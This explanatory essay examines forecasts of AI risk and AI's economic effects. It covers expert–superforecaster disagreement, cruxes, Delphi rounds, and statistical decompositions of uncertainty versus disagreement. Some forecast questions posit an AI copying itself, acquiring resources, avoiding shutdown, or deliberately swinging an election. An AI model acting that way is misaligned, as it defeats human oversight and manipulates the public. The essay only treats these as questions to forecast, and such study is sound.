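People's estimates of very small probabilities also depend on how researchers ask for them. In a parallel survey, members of the public gave a median of 2% for extinction from AI by 2100. After the researchers showed them a list of known rare events with their probabilities, the same people's median was 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. When the researchers removed the rarest examples, several respondents chose the lowest number left on the list. They may have meant only "extremely unlikely". Experts and superforecasters are probably less suggestible, but as of Karger's 2024 interview, his team had not yet tried the experiment on them. Until someone does, it is hard to know how much of an eightfold gap reflects beliefs about AI rather than the way people choose small numbers.

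### Looking for cruxes

The tournament's discussions were often poor. One participant recalled waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting their own reasoning in the meantime. They also said they never got to know their teammates, who were "mostly anonymous usernames". Karger saw some excellent exchanges and others that resembled ten-year-olds arguing about something they didn't understand. Perhaps the two groups never properly heard each other's arguments.

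To find out, the institute followed the tournament with its adversarial collaboration on AI risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, which had 22 participants and ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had given low forecasts in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. They read background material, debated online and in video calls, and heard from outside specialists. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

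At the start, the sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 (extinction or an unrecoverable collapse) was 0.10%, and the concerned group's was 25%. Eight weeks later, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. Many participants attributed their changes to events outside the project. Each group had 11 people, so a couple of them can move the median.

Much of the work went into finding cruxes, which are near-term questions whose answers would greatly change a person's forecast of the long-term risk. Participants considered about 40, most of which will resolve by 2030. For each, they gave the probability of a "yes" and said how each answer, "yes" or "no", would change their forecast of catastrophe.

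The value of a crux to one person depends on how much an answer would change their forecast and how likely that answer is. The sceptics gave about a 1% chance that METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A "yes" would raise their forecast of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. For their forecasts to be consistent, a "no" must lower it to 0.091%, because 0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × 0.091% = 0.1%. The average size of the change is then 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.009, or about 0.018 percentage points. The question is therefore of little value to the sceptics in advance, because they think the answer that would change their forecast most is very unlikely.

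For a crux to bring two people's forecasts closer together, they must also disagree about how it will turn out. Someone with consistent forecasts cannot expect their forecast to move in either direction on average, since any likely rise must be balanced by a possible fall. If both people give the crux the same probability, this holds for both forecasts, so the expected gap between them cannot shrink. Many of the tournament's short-term questions failed for this reason. Morris notes that experts and superforecasters often gave similar answers to them while disagreeing strongly about the long-term risks the questions were supposed to predict.

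The METR question would do more than any other to bring the sides together, because a "yes" would worry the sceptics and a "no" would reassure the concerned group. But the Forecasting Research Institute calculated that knowing the answer would close the gap between a typical pair by only about 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points, or 5%. Questions about near-term economic effects and many measures of AI progress would narrow it even less.

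The other leading cruxes differed between the groups. A war between major powers would matter most to the concerned group, perhaps because it would speed up investment in AI. The sceptics would respond more to a technology capable of killing everyone, or to an AI system that deliberately swung an election. Each group would also change its mind if its own peers did (AI safety researchers for the concerned group, other superforecasters for the sceptics), but neither would pay much attention to the other side's peers.

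These results may understate how far opinions could move by 2030. Participants considered each crux separately, but the outcomes of several could move opinions in the same direction. Asking about every combination was impossible, because even 30 yes-or-no questions have more than a billion possible sets of answers. Karger also knew of no good data on whether people can predict how they will respond to new information.

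### What the two sides still disagreed about

Once the groups discussed longer periods and a wider range of harms, they looked less sharply divided into believers and disbelievers. The table combines figures from the institute's summary and Karger's interview.

| Forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI surpasses human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
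| Powerful AI is developed by 2100 but not widely used, because people coordinate to stop it or it costs too much | 20% | 4% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI causes extinction, a huge fall in population or very low well-being within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Both groups expected very capable AI this century and serious danger eventually. The sceptics thought that danger was spread over many centuries, while the concerned group expected most of it before 2100. Some sceptics thought AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe harm, or that a long list of tasks would still require people. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

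The two groups also had different general views of history. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group thought about the extinctions of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, whereas the sceptics wanted real demonstrations.

### Why the disagreement persists

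People with different starting assumptions can read the same evidence in the same way and stay far apart. Suppose a sceptic at 0.1% and a concerned person at 25% agree that a discovery should multiply the odds of a catastrophe by ten. The sceptic moves to 1% and the concerned person to 77%. Both have followed Bayes' rule, but the gap in percentage points has tripled.

The form of the argument can widen the gap further. If a catastrophe requires five things to happen, someone who gives each an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, puts the risk at 33%. Someone who gives each a 30% chance puts it at 0.24%. But the concerned group's first point was that survival requires many things to go right. If it requires five, each with an 80% chance given the earlier ones, the chance of survival is 33% and the risk is 67%. The estimate therefore depends heavily on which outcome a person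 treats as the default. The institute thought that the groups summarised each other's arguments well, but a reader of its results noticed that the sceptics' summary had left out the point about survival.

Another reader suggested that the concerned group relied on longer arguments because it had the burden of proof. A sceptic can say that no technology has ever wiped out humanity, but someone who expects a break with history has to explain how it would happen. A third reader replied that long arguments about the future usually turn out to be wrong, whatever the reason for making them.

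The tournament gives some support to the idea that people start from different assumptions. The two groups agreed about natural disasters, where there is a record to start from. Participants who gave high forecasts for AI also tended to give high forecasts for biological and nuclear threats, which may reflect a general view of how fragile the world is. But they may instead think that AI will make biological weapons or nuclear war more likely.

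The choice of participants probably explains part of the gap. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. In the adversarial collaboration, the organisers chose people for their opposing views, so its gap of about 20 percentage points is not an estimate of how far experts and superforecasters differ in general. But selection doesn't explain why most people held much the same views after months of argument, unless those who volunteer are also unusually stubborn. Some readers suspected that personality matters, and the institute noticed that the sceptics were more punctual and communicative, but neither study tested the effect of personality.

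The superforecasters' limited knowledge of AI is a weaker explanation. The median sceptic spent two working weeks studying the subject and changed their forecast by 0.02 percentage points. Two weeks is far less than a career in AI research, but it was enough to learn the main arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* also found the two groups about equally accurate overall on the tournament questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

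Superforecasters gave low forecasts only partly because they expected slow progress. Hadshar reports that, after the tournament, participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 assuming that AI would transform the economy by 2070, for example by becoming a cheap and complete substitute for human labour. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', compared with nine times without the assumption. Most of the disagreement was therefore about what would happen after advanced AI arrived.

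Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that incentives played a part. When people know nobody will check their forecasts soon, they may look for evidence that confirms what they already believe. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future, and they overestimated how worried other people were.

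The first of these findings can be explained without bias, since someone who expects AI progress to accelerate sharply will agree with everyone else about next year and disagree about 2080. The second is better evidence of bias, although people may also misjudge general opinion because they mostly talk to like-minded colleagues. Researchers could test for bias directly by randomly assigning some participants to receive quick feedback on their accuracy and checking whether they converge more, but the tournament did not do this.

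The tournament paid people for accurately predicting the two groups' forecasts. Those who did this best were less worried than average. Among the five AI experts in the top fifth for accuracy on this task, the median probability given for extinction by 2100 was 0.24%, against 3% for AI experts as a whole. If people who are good at predicting opinions are also good at predicting events, this supports the lower forecasts. But the superforecasters outscored the experts only in predicting other superforecasters, and they may have done so because they belong to a small community whose members often discuss forecasts with one another.

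Of the possible explanations for the disagreement, different starting assumptions fit the evidence best, partly because they also explain why the groups agreed about asteroids. Differing incentives are also a plausible explanation, but so far the evidence for them consists of patterns that could have other causes. The studies rule out the simplest explanation, that the two sides had not heard each other's arguments.

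### Anonymous rounds

In the tournament, experts and superforecasters first worked in separate teams and then met as two groups. One participant thought this encouraged "tribal stubbornness". The Delphi method is designed to avoid such pressures by keeping people anonymous. Participants answer alone, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and revise their own answers, usually over several rounds.

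*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports a Delphi study in which 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds in late 2025. The experts came from 37 countries and worked in research, industry, government and civil society, according to IDM's trade-press article on the study, *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. For each risk, the experts spread probability over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, once assuming that current practice continues and once assuming that society adopts cost-effective safeguards.

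Under current practice, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. With safeguards, five stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed above 5%. The five were dangerous AI capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power.

These forecasts are about much smaller events than the tournament's, although they sound far more alarming. In the Delphi study, a catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy or privacy. In the tournament, it meant the deaths of about 800 million people.

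Readers also cannot combine the 24 risks as if they were independent, because the categories overlap. One cyberattack, for example, could involve dangerous capabilities, weapons and false information. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. With overlapping risks, it could be much lower.

The experts still disagreed on priorities after three rounds of feedback. When they named their three greatest concerns, weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by concentration of power with 23.5% and disinformation with 22.1%. If everyone had picked at random, each risk would have received 12.5%.

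Convergence would not necessarily have meant better forecasts, because anonymity removes the pressure to agree with a famous colleague but people may still move towards the group's answer. Suppose the five forecasters from the previous section, who answered 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 50%, see their median of 5% and each move halfway towards it. Their new answers are 3%, 3.5%, 5%, 12.5% and 27.5%. The range has halved and the mean has fallen from 15.6% to 10.3%, but nobody has learned anything about the event, so an analyst would be wrong to take the narrower range as a sign of greater certainty.

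Organisers could separate learning from conformity by showing some participants only the group's numbers and others only its reasons. If those who see only the numbers revise their forecasts just as much, they are probably conforming. Once the questions resolve, organisers can also check whether revisions made forecasts more accurate or only more similar. The 2026 study's forecasts run to 2030, so that check is still some years away. The study also had no separate group of superforecasters, so it cannot show whether anonymous rounds would bring them closer to experts.

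### Combining the forecasts of two camps

If the two groups remain far apart after discussion, a single median may not represent anyone's view. If all 11 sceptics in the adversarial collaboration had answered 0.12% and all 11 concerned participants had answered 20%, the median of all 22 forecasts would be 10.06%. Adding one more sceptic would lower it to 0.12%, while adding one more concerned participant instead would raise it to 20%. The geometric mean of the odds would change less, but it gives a probability of 1.7%, which doesn't represent either group's view.

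An average at least has a clear meaning here. If a reader gives the concerned group a probability *w* of being right, and the sceptics the remaining probability, the combined forecast is *w* × 20% + (1 − *w*) × 0.12%. A weight of one-half gives about 10%, and a weight of one-tenth gives 2.1%. The result depends mostly on how far the reader trusts the concerned group, so it is more honest to publish both forecasts and let readers see the effect of the weight.

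The camps also don't always match the division between experts and superforecasters. Two of the 11 sceptics were experts, and the top-scoring AI experts in the tournament were closer to the typical superforecaster than to their own group's median. Separate medians for the two groups can therefore hide a split within either one. A plot of the individual forecasts would show the split, and the written reasons would show what each camp believes.

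For some decisions, it makes no difference which group's judgement is used. Hadshar reports that the tournament's participants also said how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among efforts to reduce different threats to humanity. Both experts and superforecasters gave the largest share to reducing the threat from AI.

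## How much of the spread is uncertainty, and how much is disagreement?

A pooled distribution can be wide because the group is split into two confident camps, or because its members all agree that the outcome is hard to predict. The width alone does not show which, but the law of total variance divides the spread into disagreement between forecasters and the uncertainty in their individual forecasts.

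The square root of a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is the standard deviation, which is in the same units as the forecast. To draw an outcome from a pooled distribution, pick a forecaster at random and then draw an outcome *y* from that person's distribution. Call the person's mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ², and the average of all N means μ̄. The distance of the outcome from the overall mean has two parts:

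y − μ̄ = (y − μᵢ) + (μᵢ − μ̄)

Squaring this gives the square of each part plus twice their product. For any one forecaster, the second part is a fixed number and the first averages zero, so the product averages zero too. The square of the first part averages σᵢ². Averaging over all the forecasters gives the law:

total variance = (1/N) Σ σᵢ² + (1/N) Σ (μᵢ − μ̄)²

The first term is the average of the individual variances, which measures within-forecaster uncertainty. The second is the variance of the individual means, which measures between-forecaster disagreement. If the forecasters are weighted unequally, their weights replace 1/N.

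The table shows two invented panels, each with four people forecasting a percentage. For the last row, we assume that each person's distribution is normal.

| | Unsure panel | Divided panel |
|---|---|---|
| Individual means | 25, 25, 35, 35 | 18, 18, 42, 42 |
| Each person's standard deviation | 12 | 5 |
| Average individual variance | 144 | 25 |
| Variance of the means | 25 | 144 |
| Total variance | 169 | 169 |
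| Pooled chance of an outcome between 25% and 35% | 30% | 8% |

Both pools have a mean of 30% and a standard deviation of 13 points. Individual uncertainty makes up 85% of the variance in the first, unsure panel and 15% in the second, divided panel. Whatever the outcome, at least two members of the divided panel will miss by 12 points or more, over twice the standard deviation they gave. Members of that panel have good reason to compare their evidence and reasoning, while the unsure panel would probably gain more from new data than from argument.

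*Uncertain and Asymmetric Forecasts* (2024) notes that "uncertainty" can refer to either the average individual variance or the variance of the pool. For the divided panel, the first is 25 and the second is 169.

### LEAP's split

Murphy and colleagues fit a curve to each person's three percentiles. They use a beta curve when the answer has both a lower and an upper limit, as a percentage does, and a gamma curve when it has only one limit, as an amount of investment does. Each curve has two adjustable parameters, so it usually cannot pass through all three percentiles exactly, and the researchers choose the parameters that minimize the squared gaps between the curve and the percentiles. They then apply the law of total variance to the pooled curves.

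Across all the questions that asked for percentiles, individual uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variance in experts' forecasts and disagreement for 51%. Uncertainty accounted for 53% on the question about driverless ride-hailing in 2030, and 41% on the question about AI-discovered drugs' share of new drug sales in 2030.

In the forecasts of AI-assisted work hours, both individual uncertainty and disagreement were larger for 2030 than for 2025. The pool's standard deviation rose from 5.7 percentage points to 22. The part due to individual uncertainty rose from about 4.6 points to 16, and the part due to disagreement from about 3.4 to 15, so individual uncertainty's share of the variance fell from 65% to 53%. The two parts combine through their squares, so 16 and 15 make 22 rather than 31.

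Disagreement can make up a large share of the total variance even when only one forecaster disagrees with the rest. Suppose that four forecasters each have a mean of 10%, a fifth has a mean of 60%, and all five have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Disagreement makes up 80% of the total variance, but without the fifth forecaster it would make up none. One outlier has this much influence because the variance squares each mean's distance from the overall mean.

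### Three ranges for the same forecast

The median expert expected generative AI to assist 18% of US work hours in 2030. Murphy and colleagues report three easily confused ranges around that figure. The table shows all three for this question and two others.

| Range | Work hours, 2030 | Driverless trips, 2030 | New drug sales, 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle half of the pooled distribution | 7.3–34.6% | 6.9–46.2% | 8.4–53.8% |
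| Middle half of experts' central estimates | 9–30% | 10–40% | 10–50% |
| Median 25th and 75th percentiles | 9–28% | 8–35% | 10–43% |

Only the pooled range combines uncertainty and disagreement. The range of central estimates reflects only disagreement between experts, while the median percentiles reflect how unsure a typical expert was. For work hours, these last two ranges both happen to start at 9%. A quarter of the experts had a central estimate of 9% or less, and the median expert saw a 25% chance that the share would be 9% or less.

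The range between the median percentiles may not match any one person's answer. Suppose three people give middle ranges of 5–15%, 10–40% and 20–30%. The median lower end is 10% and the median upper end is 30%, but nobody gave a range of 10–30%. That range is 20 points wide, although two of the three people gave ranges only 10 points wide. Murphy and colleagues warn against reading such a range as an ordinary confidence interval, and they plan to report the widths of individual ranges in future.

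### Adding the pace of AI progress

People may disagree about the economy of 2030 because they expect different AI systems, or because they expect the same systems to have different effects. The Forecasting Research Institute designed *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* to separate these two sources of disagreement. It invited 4,866 experts, of whom 147 finished the survey and 121 met its criteria for inclusion. The survey took eight hours on average. The experts earned $100 an hour and could win prizes for their written reasons.

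Participants first gave probabilities for three levels of AI capability by the end of 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere that human drivers can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

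A capability counted only if AI could provide it as cheaply and reliably as people do, whether or not it was widely used. Economists gave the three scenarios average probabilities of 38.6%, 47.4% and 14.0%.

Participants then forecast economic outcomes for 2030 and 2050, both overall and under each scenario. The median economist expected annual growth in US gross domestic product (GDP) to average 2.5% over the five years to 2030, or 3.3% if AI progress was rapid. For a few outcomes, including GDP growth, participants also gave 10th and 90th percentiles, but only for their overall forecast and for the rapid scenario.

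The researchers therefore had to infer what each person believed about the other two scenarios, which they treated as one. They did this by solving the law of total variance for the unknown terms. Suppose an economist's overall growth forecast has a mean of 2.5% and a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points (a variance of 2.25). The economist gives rapid progress a 14% chance and, in that case, expects growth of 3.5% with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points.

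Growth in the slow and moderate scenarios must average (2.5 − 0.14 × 3.5)/0.86, or about 2.3%, for the means to be consistent. The rapid scenario contributes 0.14 × (2² + 1²) = 0.70 to the variance, because its mean is 1 point above the overall mean. The slow and moderate scenarios must contribute the remaining 1.55, which implies that their combined standard deviation is about 1.3 points.

This calculation can fail. If the same person gave rapid progress a 50% chance, that scenario alone would contribute 2.5, more than the total of 2.25, so the variance of the rest would have to be negative. The institute removed such answers from the analysis. It reports in the main text that 11% to 21% of economists' answers failed this way, depending on the question and year, but gives 6% to 16% in the appendix.

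### A worked example with two forecasters

With scenarios included, the variance has four parts:

- uncertainty within scenarios, because people would be unsure of growth even if they knew the pace of AI progress;
- disagreement within scenarios, because people expect different growth from the same pace;
- uncertainty between scenarios, because each person is unsure which scenario will happen;
- disagreement between scenarios, because people give the scenarios different probabilities.

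The Forecasting Research Institute illustrates the calculation with two imaginary forecasters of GDP growth. Each one's forecast has a standard deviation of 0.9 points under rapid progress and 0.6 points otherwise.

| Forecaster | Chance of rapid progress | Mean growth if rapid | Mean growth otherwise | Overall mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 8.0% | 2.0% | 4.4% |
| B | 10% | 6.0% | 2.4% | 2.76% |

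The average probability of rapid progress is 25%. A supplies four-fifths of that probability, so A's forecast gets four-fifths of the weight within the rapid scenario, where the pooled mean is 7.6%. In the other scenario, B supplies three-fifths of the probability and the pooled mean is 2.24%. The four parts are then as follows:

- Uncertainty within scenarios is 0.25 × 0.9² + 0.75 × 0.6² = 0.47.
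- Disagreement within scenarios is the variance of the two forecasters' means around 7.6% and 2.24%, weighted by the chance of each scenario. It comes to 0.19.
- Uncertainty between scenarios depends on the gap between the pooled means, which is 5.36 points. For a person who gives rapid progress a probability *p*, it is p(1 − p) × 5.36². This is 6.90 for A and 2.59 for B, an average of 4.74.
- Disagreement between scenarios is the variance of the two probabilities, 0.15² = 0.0225, times 5.36², or 0.65.

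The total spread is 6.05, and differences between scenarios account for 89% of it. Each forecaster's uncertainty about which scenario will happen contributes 78% of the total, and disagreement between forecasters about the scenarios' probabilities contributes 11%. Within scenarios, uncertainty contributes 8% and disagreement 3%.

Most of the variance is uncertainty. The two parts that measure disagreement add up to 0.84, and 77% of that comes from forecasters giving different probabilities for the pace of AI. Comparing those two parts with each other, rather than with the total variance, shows why forecasters disagree.

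### What the experts' forecasts showed

The real forecasts were very different from the example. The table gives the shares of variance for economists and AI experts together. Labour force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, and wealth is the share of wealth held by the richest 10% of households.

| Outcome | Uncertainty within scenarios | Disagreement within scenarios | Uncertainty about the scenario | Disagreement about the scenario |
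|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, 2030 | 79.1% | 15.5% | 5.1% | 0.4% |
| GDP growth, 2050 | 69.1% | 26.3% | 4.2% | 0.3% |
| Participation, 2030 | 84.0% | 13.7% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Participation, 2050 | 44.7% | 51.5% | 3.4% | 0.4% |
| Wealth, 2030 | 78.9% | 15.9% | 4.7% | 0.5% |
| Wealth, 2050 | 79.2% | 18.7% | 1.9% | 0.2% |

A typical expert would still be very unsure about growth in 2030 after learning how fast AI had progressed. Experts also disagreed much more about growth within a scenario than about which scenario would happen. Superforecasters showed the same pattern, with slightly less disagreement. Disagreement about growth within scenarios made up 10.8% of the variance in their forecasts, and disagreement about which scenario would happen made up 0.5%.

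Disagreement within scenarios mattered more for 2050 on all three outcomes, and most of all on participation. Among AI experts alone, it made up 62% of the variance in the 2050 participation forecast.

### Is the disagreement about AI or about economics?

The Forecasting Research Institute concluded from its results that experts disagree mainly about the economic effects of highly capable AI, and much less about whether such AI will arrive. In 2025, Cunningham had argued the opposite, that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics".

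The 0.4% figure could hardly have been large, so its contrast with 15.5% is less decisive than it seems. Economists' forecasts imply that average growth would be only about 1 percentage point higher with rapid progress than without it. Even if 14% of economists had been certain of rapid progress and the rest certain that it would not happen, disagreement about the pace would have made up only about 5% of the variance in their growth forecasts.

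This partly supports the institute, because the small gap itself reflects a belief about economics. Similarly, a simpler comparison found that economists who gave rapid progress an above-median probability forecast only slightly higher growth than the others, and the two groups' forecasts overlapped heavily.

But some of the disagreement within scenarios is about AI. Treating slow and moderate progress as one scenario hides a large difference of opinion, since a quarter of economists gave slow progress a chance of less than 17% and a quarter gave it 60% or more. This difference has little effect on growth forecasts for 2030. For example, one economist might give slow and moderate progress 60% and 30%, and another might give them 17% and 65%. If both accept the median growth forecasts of 2.0% for slow progress and 2.6% for moderate, their averages for the combined scenario are 2.2% and 2.5%.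 That difference would account for less than 1% of the total variance, which is more than the share for disagreement about the pace but far less than 15.5%.

The institute also raises the possibility that experts expected different growth because they were thinking of different AI. Each scenario covers research, software, robotics and other abilities, and "rapid" has no upper limit, so one expert may imagine AI that only just qualifies while another imagines something far beyond it. The institute thinks this had little effect, since people who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in thinking tasks and slower progress in robotics.

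This objection is stronger for the 2050 forecasts, because the scenarios describe AI in 2030 and leave the next twenty years open. Two experts could agree about economics and about AI in 2030, but still disagree about participation in 2050 because they expect different AI systems by then. The split would count their disagreement as disagreement within a scenario, which may help explain why that share reaches 51.5%.

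Disagreement within scenarios may also have nothing to do with AI. An economist who is gloomy about trade or an ageing population will forecast lower growth in every scenario. Of the 16.1% of economists' variance in 2030 growth that came from disagreement within scenarios, 10.5 percentage points arose in the slow and moderate scenarios and 5.6 in the rapid one. The rapid scenario contributed less because economists thought it unlikely, even though they disagreed about twice as much within it, with a standard deviation of about 1 point compared with half a point in the other two. A better test would calculate how much each person expects rapid progress to raise growth, and measure how much those differences vary from person to person.

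The results for 2030 are good evidence that these experts' growth forecasts differ for reasons other than the pace of AI. They do not show how much of the remaining disagreement is about AI's economic effects. They also may not apply to the wider public debate, because the sample may have missed the people who expect the fastest progress, as the institute acknowledges.

### Why the two studies' shares differ

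Uncertainty made up about half of the variance in LEAP, but in the survey's forecasts of GDP growth in 2030, the two kinds of uncertainty together made up 84%. The main reason for the difference is probably the choice of questions. LEAP asked mostly about new, fast-growing activities, where central estimates can differ widely, as they did on ride-hailing. GDP growth has decades of records, which the survey displayed prominently, and half of the experts had central estimates between 2% and 3%.

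Forecasts of inflation, another familiar statistic, show an even stronger pattern. *Tolerable Inflation, Intolerable Uncertainty* (2026) applies the same split to a survey of forecasters and finds that individual uncertainty makes up nine-tenths of the variance when inflation is at its target. When inflation is below the target, disagreement makes up a larger share, because forecasters move further apart while each remains as confident as before.

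In February 2026, LEAP gave its own panel a shorter version of the economic survey. Half of LEAP's experts had central estimates of GDP growth in 2030 between 2.2% and 3.1%, while the median 10th and 90th percentiles were 0.6% and 5.1%. If these figures came from normal curves, disagreement would account for roughly 13% of the variance. On AI questions, the same panel's spread was split evenly between uncertainty and disagreement, so differences between the two groups of participants cannot explain much of the contrast.

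The studies also ask for different percentiles. LEAP usually asks for the 25th and 75th, and the economic survey asked for the 10th and 90th. If someone gives quartiles of 10 and 30, a normal curve fitted to them has a standard deviation of 14.8 and puts the 10th and 90th percentiles at about 1 and 39. But if asked for the 10th and 90th percentiles instead, the same person might answer 5 and 35. Those answers imply a standard deviation of 11.7, which reduces the person's estimated variance by more than a third even though their beliefs have not changed.

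The researchers also chose different curves. The economic survey used normal curves for GDP growth, gamma curves for household income, and beta curves for outcomes with a lower and an upper limit. A normal curve is symmetrical, which suited economists' typical forecast for rapid progress by 2030, with a median of 3.3% and 10th and 90th percentiles of 1.2% and 5.5%. It suited the 2050 forecast less well because the 90th percentile, 7%, was further from the median of 3.5% than the 10th percentile, 1%.

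Removing inconsistent answers may have biased the economic survey's results. An answer was most likely to fail the consistency check if the person gave rapid progress a high probability and had a narrow overall range. Dropping people with narrow ranges raises the average individual variance, and dropping those who expect rapid progress can reduce the measured disagreement about its pace. LEAP's checks changed or excluded less than 1% of forecasts.

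The four-part split also measures total disagreement slightly differently from LEAP's simpler split. In the example with forecasters A and B, the two disagreement parts make up 13.8% of the variance. Under LEAP's split, disagreement is the variance of their overall means (4.4% and 2.76%), which makes up 11.1%. The second figure is lower because A expects higher growth than B with rapid progress but lower growth without it, and these differences partly cancel in the overall means. The discrepancy is small here, but it is another reason not to compare the studies' percentages too closely.

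### How much depends on the tails

Variance depends heavily on extreme outcomes, which forecasters described least. For example, on LEAP's question about private investment in AI in 2030, the median answers at the three percentiles were $175 billion, $260 billion and $400 billion. A gamma curve fits these figures well, and so does a lognormal curve, which is a normal curve for the logarithm of the amount.

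| Result | Gamma curve | Lognormal curve |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | $176 billion | $215 billion |
| 99th percentile | $855 billion | $1,100 billion |
| Chance of more than $1 trillion | 0.3% | 1.5% |

The two curves are nearly the same over the middle half of the distribution, but the lognormal curve gives about five times the chance of investment above $1 trillion, and its variance is 50% larger. If every forecaster's variance rose by that much and the means stayed the same, a split of 50% uncertainty and 50% disagreement would become 60% and 40%. LEAP's finding of 49% and 51% is therefore evidence that both parts are large, but not that one is larger than the other.

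Asking for the 10th and 90th percentiles, as the Forecasting Research Institute did in the economic survey, makes the results depend less on which curve is fitted to the answers. But the institute also capped GDP growth at 10% and set a floor of 45% for labour force participation, so that a few outliers would not dominate the variance. A quarter of AI experts had central estimates of 10% or more for GDP growth in 2050 under rapid progress, so the cap affected more than a few outliers. In the economists' pooled distribution for the same scenario, about 14% of the probability for participation lay below 45%. These bounds make the results more stable by removing some of the measured disagreement about the most extreme futures.

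The shape of a pooled distribution can also mislead. *Uncertain and Asymmetric Forecasts* shows that two forecasts with longer tails on the high side can produce a pool with a longer tail on the low side, because their centres differ. To learn which direction forecasters worry about, it is better to measure the asymmetry of each person's distribution and average the results.

### Does more disagreement mean a larger error?

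Total variance, which includes disagreement, can overstate how far the average forecast is likely to miss. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) gives an example with three forecasters whose average individual variance is 3.5. Disagreement raises the variance of their pool to about 4.17. This is nearly 50% higher than the expected squared error of their average forecast, which is only 2.83 because some of their individual errors cancel.

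A rise in disagreement does not always mean a larger error, either. Knüppel and Krüger (2021) prove that, under certain conditions, disagreement within a pool does not help predict squared errors. In their basic example, the outcome is the sum of two pieces of news and a random shock, and each of two forecasters sees one piece of news.

Suppose there is no shock and the two pieces are unrelated, so each forecaster reports the piece they saw. If the pieces are +2 and −2, the forecasters are 4 points apart and their average matches the outcome of 0. If the pieces are +4 and 0, the forecasters are still 4 points apart, but their average is 2 and the outcome is 4. If both pieces are +2, the forecasters agree completely, but their average is again 2 points too low.

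The proof requires all the quantities to follow a joint normal distribution, among other conditions that long-range AI forecasts may not meet. Disagreement might be a better sign of error when forecasters rely on different theories than when they have different information. But it can't reveal an error that all the forecasters share, and whether it predicts other errors needs to be checked against resolved questions.

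## What does it mean when the two medians agree?

On most questions about AI, experts and superforecasters give LEAP similar answers. Murphy and colleagues compared the two groups on 68 forecasts from the first three surveys, using only questions where one direction clearly meant more AI progress. They found no statistically significant difference in 69% of the comparisons. Superforecasters expected less progress than experts in 26%, and more in 4%.

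People who say that two groups agree may be making any of four claims:

- the groups' medians are close (equal centres);
- their answers also have the same spread and shape (equal distributions);
- a statistical test could not tell them apart (no detected difference);
- each group's answer is a reason to trust the other's (mutual confirmation).

The 69% figure shows only that a test detected no difference. The claim that experts and superforecasters confirm each other's forecasts matters most to someone who has to act on a forecast, and it needs much stronger evidence.

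### How LEAP compares the two groups

Murphy and colleagues measure the difference between groups with Cliff's delta. It compares every expert with every superforecaster, and equals the number of pairs in which the expert's forecast is higher, minus the number in which it is lower, divided by the total number of pairs. If three experts forecast 10%, 20% and 40%, and two superforecasters forecast 5% and 15%, the expert is higher in five of the six pairs and lower in one, so delta is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. A delta of 1 would mean that every expert's forecast was higher than every superforecaster's, and 0 means that neither group tends to be higher.

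The Mann–Whitney test gives the probability that chance alone would produce a delta at least this far from zero. There are ten equally likely ways to label two of the same five people "superforecaster" at random and the other three "expert", and four of them give a delta of at least 0.67 in either direction. The probability, or p-value, is therefore 40%, so even a large delta is weak evidence of a real difference with so few people. LEAP counts a difference as significant if the p-value is below 5%.

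The clearest exception to the general agreement is the question about driverless ride-hailing. Experts gave significantly higher forecasts than superforecasters at all three percentiles for both 2027 and 2030, with deltas between 0.31 and 0.45. For 2030, the central estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters. The delta for that comparison was 0.37, which means that if we paired each expert with each superforecaster and ignored ties, the expert's forecast would be higher in about 68% of pairs.

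Drug discovery is the only subject on which superforecasters were more optimistic. The two groups did not differ significantly on AI-discovered drugs' share of new drug sales in 2027 or 2030, but for 2040 the median superforecaster expected 45% and the median expert 25%. The question's wording may explain part of this gap. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), most people with high forecasts interpreted "AI-discovered" broadly, while those with low forecasts tended to question whether drugs found with simpler statistical tools would count.

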